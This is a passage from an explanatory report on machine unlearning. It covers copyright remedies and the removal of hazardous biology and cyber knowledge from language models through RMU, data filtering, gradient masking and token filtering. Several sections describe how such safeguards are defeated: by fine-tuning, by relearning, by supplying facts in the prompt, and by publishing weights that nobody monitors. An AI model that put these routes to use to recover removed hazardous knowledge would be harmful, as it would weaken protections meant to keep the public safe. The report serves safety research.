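Lee adds that "algorithmic disgorgement" has become a name for two remedies. One aims to stop a company from profiting from a model made with unlawful data, while the other resembles a product recall and targets a model for what it does, whatever data it was trained on. The two remedies can cover different models, as the Rite Aid case shows. The order in that case covered models derived from the images that Rite Aid collected. These may not have included the model that had misidentified its customers, because Rite Aid had obtained its face recognition system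 from another company.

Deleting a model can also hurt the companies that depend on it more than the company that trained it. If a hundred companies build services on another company's model, deleting it harms all of them, while the original company may have enough data and money to train another. Lee therefore argues that regulators should match the remedy to the harm and consider everyone who depends on the model.

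### Unlearning as a middle remedy

The largest copyright settlement so far did not require the developer to delete, retrain or edit any model. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had stored over 7 million pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Anthropic had to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and destroy the pirated files. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, so the remaining dispute was about the library of files. The authors kept any claims about the models' outputs.

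A court that wants more than payment but less than deletion could order unlearning. The order would have to specify

1. which works the developer must remove, and whether excerpts, translations and near-copies count;
2. whether the model must match one retrained without the works, or only stop reproducing them;
3. how likely a reproduction may still be, such as less than one attempt in 10,000 for any 50-token passage;
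4. which kinds of attempt count, such as ordinary questions, compression or further fine-tuning;
5. which models are covered, including saved checkpoints and models trained on the first one's outputs;
6. who runs the tests, with what access, and what happens if the model fails.

The Munich ruling shows why the second item matters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged that removing training data from a model is hard, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests output filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A filter could stop ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics. But the court also regarded the lyrics in the weights as a copy, so a filtered model on a server in Germany would apparently still breach the ban on storing them there.

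An order against reproduction is the easiest to check. A court-appointed expert with the weights could calculate the probability that the model would reproduce each passage in a book, as Cooper and colleagues did. An expert who can only use the chatbot must rely on samples. If the model reproduces none of 300 random passages, the expert can be 95% confident that it would reproduce fewer than 1% of passages under the same test. In a book of 100,000 tokens, that could still leave up to 20 passages of 50 tokens. The test should exclude famous quotations, which a model might know from reviews even if it never saw the book. It should also include fine-tuning if customers can fine-tune the model, since *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* showed that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce books again.

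An order to remove data from a model is much harder to enforce than an order to delete the model. An expert checking compliance would need a retrained model for comparison or reliable training records from before the dispute, because the weights alone are not enough to prove that a work is gone.

Unlearning is therefore a plausible remedy for outputs such as recited lyrics, if the court sets a measurable limit on them. It is a poor way to take back what a company gained from unlawful training, because a model can stop reciting a book and still keep the writing skill it learned from that book. To recover that gain, a court could order payment, or require the company to leave the works out of its next model and retire the current one by a fixed date. The second option would cost much less than immediate deletion if the company already planned to train a new model.

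### Paying creators by attribution

Some organisations want to use attribution to divide money among creators rather than to remove their work. In September 2025, the Swedish music rights society Stim introduced a licence for AI companies that requires them to use software that traces generated music to the songs it draws on.

Such a scheme would misdirect payments whenever the attribution method made an error. If the top-ranked sentences for each fact in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests had earned equal shares, at least 65% of the money would have gone to sentences that did not state the fact, though some of these may have helped the model in other ways. Those tests used text, and the error rates for music could be higher or lower. Attribution methods also give different results, so who gets paid would depend on the method chosen.

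Even perfect measurements of influence would not settle how to share the money. Suppose a model learned a melody from three recordings of the same song, any one of which would have been enough, and the melody earns €12. Removing one recording changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero and nobody gets paid. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead adds the recordings one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Each recording comes first in a third of the orders, where it contributes the full €12, so each earns €4.

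This is fairer, but calculating it exactly requires knowing how a model trained on each possible combination of recordings would behave. Three recordings have 8 combinations, and 50 have about a quadrillion. Any practical scheme has to use estimates, and its designers also have to decide whether to pay all three performers or only the songwriter.

A flat fee for each work avoids these problems because it requires proof only that the work was in the training data. The Anthropic settlement paid authors this way. A hit and an obscure recording earn the same amount under this method, but creators can check a flat fee, whereas they would have to take an attribution score largely on trust.

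### Promises to take songs out again

Some AI companies assure musicians that they can remove a song later if its owner changes their mind. Houghton (2026) reports in *Can AI Unlearn Music?* that Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy considers this promise close to fiction. Castle, who has launched an online collection of research on the subject, warns that a contract to leave songs out of future training does not prove that the songs have been removed from an existing model. Houghton advises musicians to insist on consent and payment before training begins.

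A company can always remove a song from a model by retraining without it, so Houghton's article is too pessimistic when it compares removal to taking the eggs out of a baked cake. If the company planned ahead and trained a separate module on one record label's catalogue, it can also drop the whole module when the licence ends.

Musicians have good reason to doubt that a quick edit to an ordinary model will remove a song. Houghton gives no error rates for music, but the results for text are poor. In most of their replies, the edited models that Gupta and colleagues tested still leaked facts that the edits were meant to remove. A music company that promises this kind of removal should be able to show how often its model still reproduces the song's melody, lyrics or recorded sound, and how often a model never trained on the song does the same. A musician's contract could require both figures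 and state whether "removal" covers the current model or only the next one.

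## Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users sometimes get around the refusals. Some developers therefore want a model that could not help anyone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon even if its refusals failed. This requires knowledge removal, because what the model knows about a dangerous virus has to be removed regardless of which documents it came from.

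Suppression is less adequate for hazardous knowledge than for copyrighted text. A publisher may be satisfied if a model almost never recites its books, but a single complete answer about a weapon could do enormous harm. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* treats suppression as sufficient against ordinary attempts to extract copyrighted text, but holds that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the methods in the survey reliably achieves true forgetting.

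Removing hazardous knowledge matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues, who developed the unlearning method RMU, also built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the main test of hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to make. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked about knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it, and deleted any question that an expert considered sensitive.

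Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan.

Fan and colleagues found that low multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how much a model has forgotten. The questions also test factual knowledge, so the score is weak evidence of laboratory skill, planning or tool use.

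Scores can also be too high. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions of the biology test. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

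RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the topic to be forgotten, lowered WMDP scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

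Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, not the test questions. Three older unlearning methods did worse on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of them on biology lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the general exam score by 7 points.

In later evaluations, researchers restored much of the ability that RMU and similar methods had removed. Li and colleagues had themselves suspected that RMU, which changes only three layers, might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

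Much of the research also uses models too weak to pose a serious threat. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, still tests its method on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, two small models from 2023.

### Filtering documents before training

The alternative is data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data. A perfect filter would produce the model that knowledge removal tries to match. But a developer has to choose which topics to exclude before training. Filtering cannot remove knowledge from existing models, and correcting a bad filter means training again.

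O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covers about 92% of the pretraining data.
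2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, each on 550 billion tokens in total. They repeated a little of the filtered data to reach the same total.

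Filtering did not noticeably lower performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. On the hazardous biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when the prompt left out the answer options. When the prompt included them, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts activations on harmful text.

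The advantage of filtering appeared when the models were trained further. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed topic, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards did. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge because they had never learned it.

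O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is modest in absolute terms. The extra training used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and someone who can afford that can probably afford more. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, but they did not test how hard it is to obtain.

Filtering may also work only for some kinds of behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can arise without any precise knowledge.

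They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology texts written by another model. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores. The texts may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Confining a topic to removable weights

Document filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Adjusting the filter to flag fewer irrelevant documents would let more hazardous text through.

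An earlier method called gradient routing avoids having to discard the text. It directs what a model learns about a topic into a particular part of the network, which the developer can delete after training. Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. The developer

1. reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the unwanted topic;
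2. lets text labelled as belonging to the topic change only those reserved weights;
3. sets the reserved weights to zero while the model trains on text labelled as harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them;
4. lets uncertain text change all the weights;
5. sets the reserved weights to zero permanently at the end.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the topic, unlabelled text about it in step 4 also mostly changes those weights. Removing them therefore removes much of what the model learned from that text.

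Shilov and colleagues measured this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share was smaller in larger models, although the largest model tested was still tiny.

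Selective gradient masking was also tested on a more realistic task, removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also contain some biology. A filter that removed only biology articles left this material in, while a stricter filter removed all four subjects and damaged the model's knowledge of the other three. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the related knowledge than the stricter one. Using it was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training compute.

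These models are too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the researchers could measure only how well the models predicted text. It is unknown whether the method would remove a dangerous ability from a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

### Filtering individual tokens

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, but a document filter must keep or remove the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the relevant tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous topic and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

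To label the tokens, researchers selected about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder. They used these features to label a sample of text, then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample to label the rest. The training program then excluded medical tokens from the loss. A stricter version also replaced them with a blank marker, so the model never received them as input.

The effect grew with the size of the model. With the stricter version, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to about chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left other subjects unchanged.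 When asked about medicine, the filtered models often wrote nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Token filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After training on examples of refused medical questions, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused medical and ordinary questions almost equally often. A model can apparently learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data, which resolves a common worry about filtering.

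Both teams used relearning tests to compare their methods with RMU. The table shows how much further training on the removed topic each model needed to return to the level of an unfiltered one, as a multiple of what the RMU model needed.

| Method | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.8 billion weights (Rathi and Radford) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 6.5 to 7 | 1.5 |
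| Selective gradient masking | 7 | – |
| Ignoring the loss on labelled tokens | – | 3 |
| Hiding labelled tokens completely | – | 13 |

Prevention did better than RMU in every case, but the figures for document filtering show how much the margin depends on the experiment.

### Rebuilding the knowledge from harmless parts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal would not make a model safe:

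1. Dangerous knowledge consists largely of harmless knowledge that the model has to keep.
2. A capable model can use definitions and facts that a user puts in the prompt.
3. No removal method can do better than a model that never saw the dangerous material, and that model would still have the harmless knowledge and the ability to use the prompt.

One paper argues that the developer also has to filter prompts and answers, because a user can restore removed knowledge by describing it in terms the model still understands. Its example is a model that has forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, size and stripes. A user can restore the concept by describing a big, striped cat. Removing stripes as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. The paper supports its argument with examples and reports no experiments.

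The first claim holds for tigers, because one sentence is enough to define them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because much of biology consists of experimental results that nobody can deduce from definitions. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on plenty of other biology and still could not answer the hazardous questions when the multiple-choice options were hidden. But these were small models answering factual questions, and a stronger model might deduce more. The claim is much more plausible in cybersecurity, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it.

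O'Brien and colleagues tested the second claim directly. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, so filtering did not stop them from using hazardous information they were given. But the questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result shows that the models could find an answer in a short text, which is a much easier task than guiding someone through a long project.

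The third claim is true of removal by definition, but a developer can also change the weights in ways that go beyond removal. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking largely failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. This combination of prevention and suppression worked better than either alone on several tests. But every defence in the study, including this one, failed when someone both supplied the information and trained the model further.

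The argument therefore succeeds against relying on removal alone, though its recommendation to filter prompts and answers is of little use for published weights.

### The cost to biology and security work

Hazardous and useful knowledge overlap heavily. The WMDP benchmark includes questions about viral vectors, modified viruses that can deliver genes in medical treatments. A model that fails these questions would be a poor assistant for a gene therapy researcher. In cybersecurity, removing knowledge can hinder a network's defenders as much as its attackers.

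RMU preserved scores on college-level biology and computer science but greatly lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

A developer can reduce this drawback by offering two models, a restricted one for the public and a full one for approved researchers whose identities it has checked. Selective gradient masking needs only one training run to produce both, because removing the reserved weights from the full model gives the public one. With ordinary filtering, a developer could train a separate copy on the missing material or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, give approved users' models access to a restricted database. All these arrangements require the developer to keep control of the full model.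 If it publishes only the restricted model's weights, legitimate researchers who depend on open models lose the knowledge too.

### Developers' practice and agents with search tools

In 2025, leading developers began to describe the risk as near-term. Anthropic, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

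Several developers also reported filtering their training data. OpenAI reported in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models released in August 2025, that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge with filters first used for GPT-4o. By early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories did some basic filtering for safety. In the statements that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether commercial filters work as well as those in the published experiments.

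The public statements these researchers cite are about filtering, refusals and classifiers that screen conversations, rather than unlearning. That fits the evidence, because unlearning has been easy to reverse and a company that hosts its own model can use classifiers instead.

Filtering may be less effective for larger models. They learn more from each document, so the few harmful ones that a filter misses could matter more. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of harmful documents needed to affect a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which implies that filters must become more accurate. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they warn that the trend could reverse.

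The other difficulty is that an agent with a search tool can find much of the filtered text again, since it mostly came from the public web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of technical papers and explain how they fit together to someone who could not have understood them alone.

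Filtering could still help a company that hosts its own agents. An agent without background knowledge has to look up and reason through each step. Rathi and Radford note that this gives monitoring software more opportunities to notice what the user is doing. The company can also restrict the agent's search tool. If the weights are published, the user chooses the tools and nobody monitors the agent, so filtering can only make the user's work slower and less reliable.
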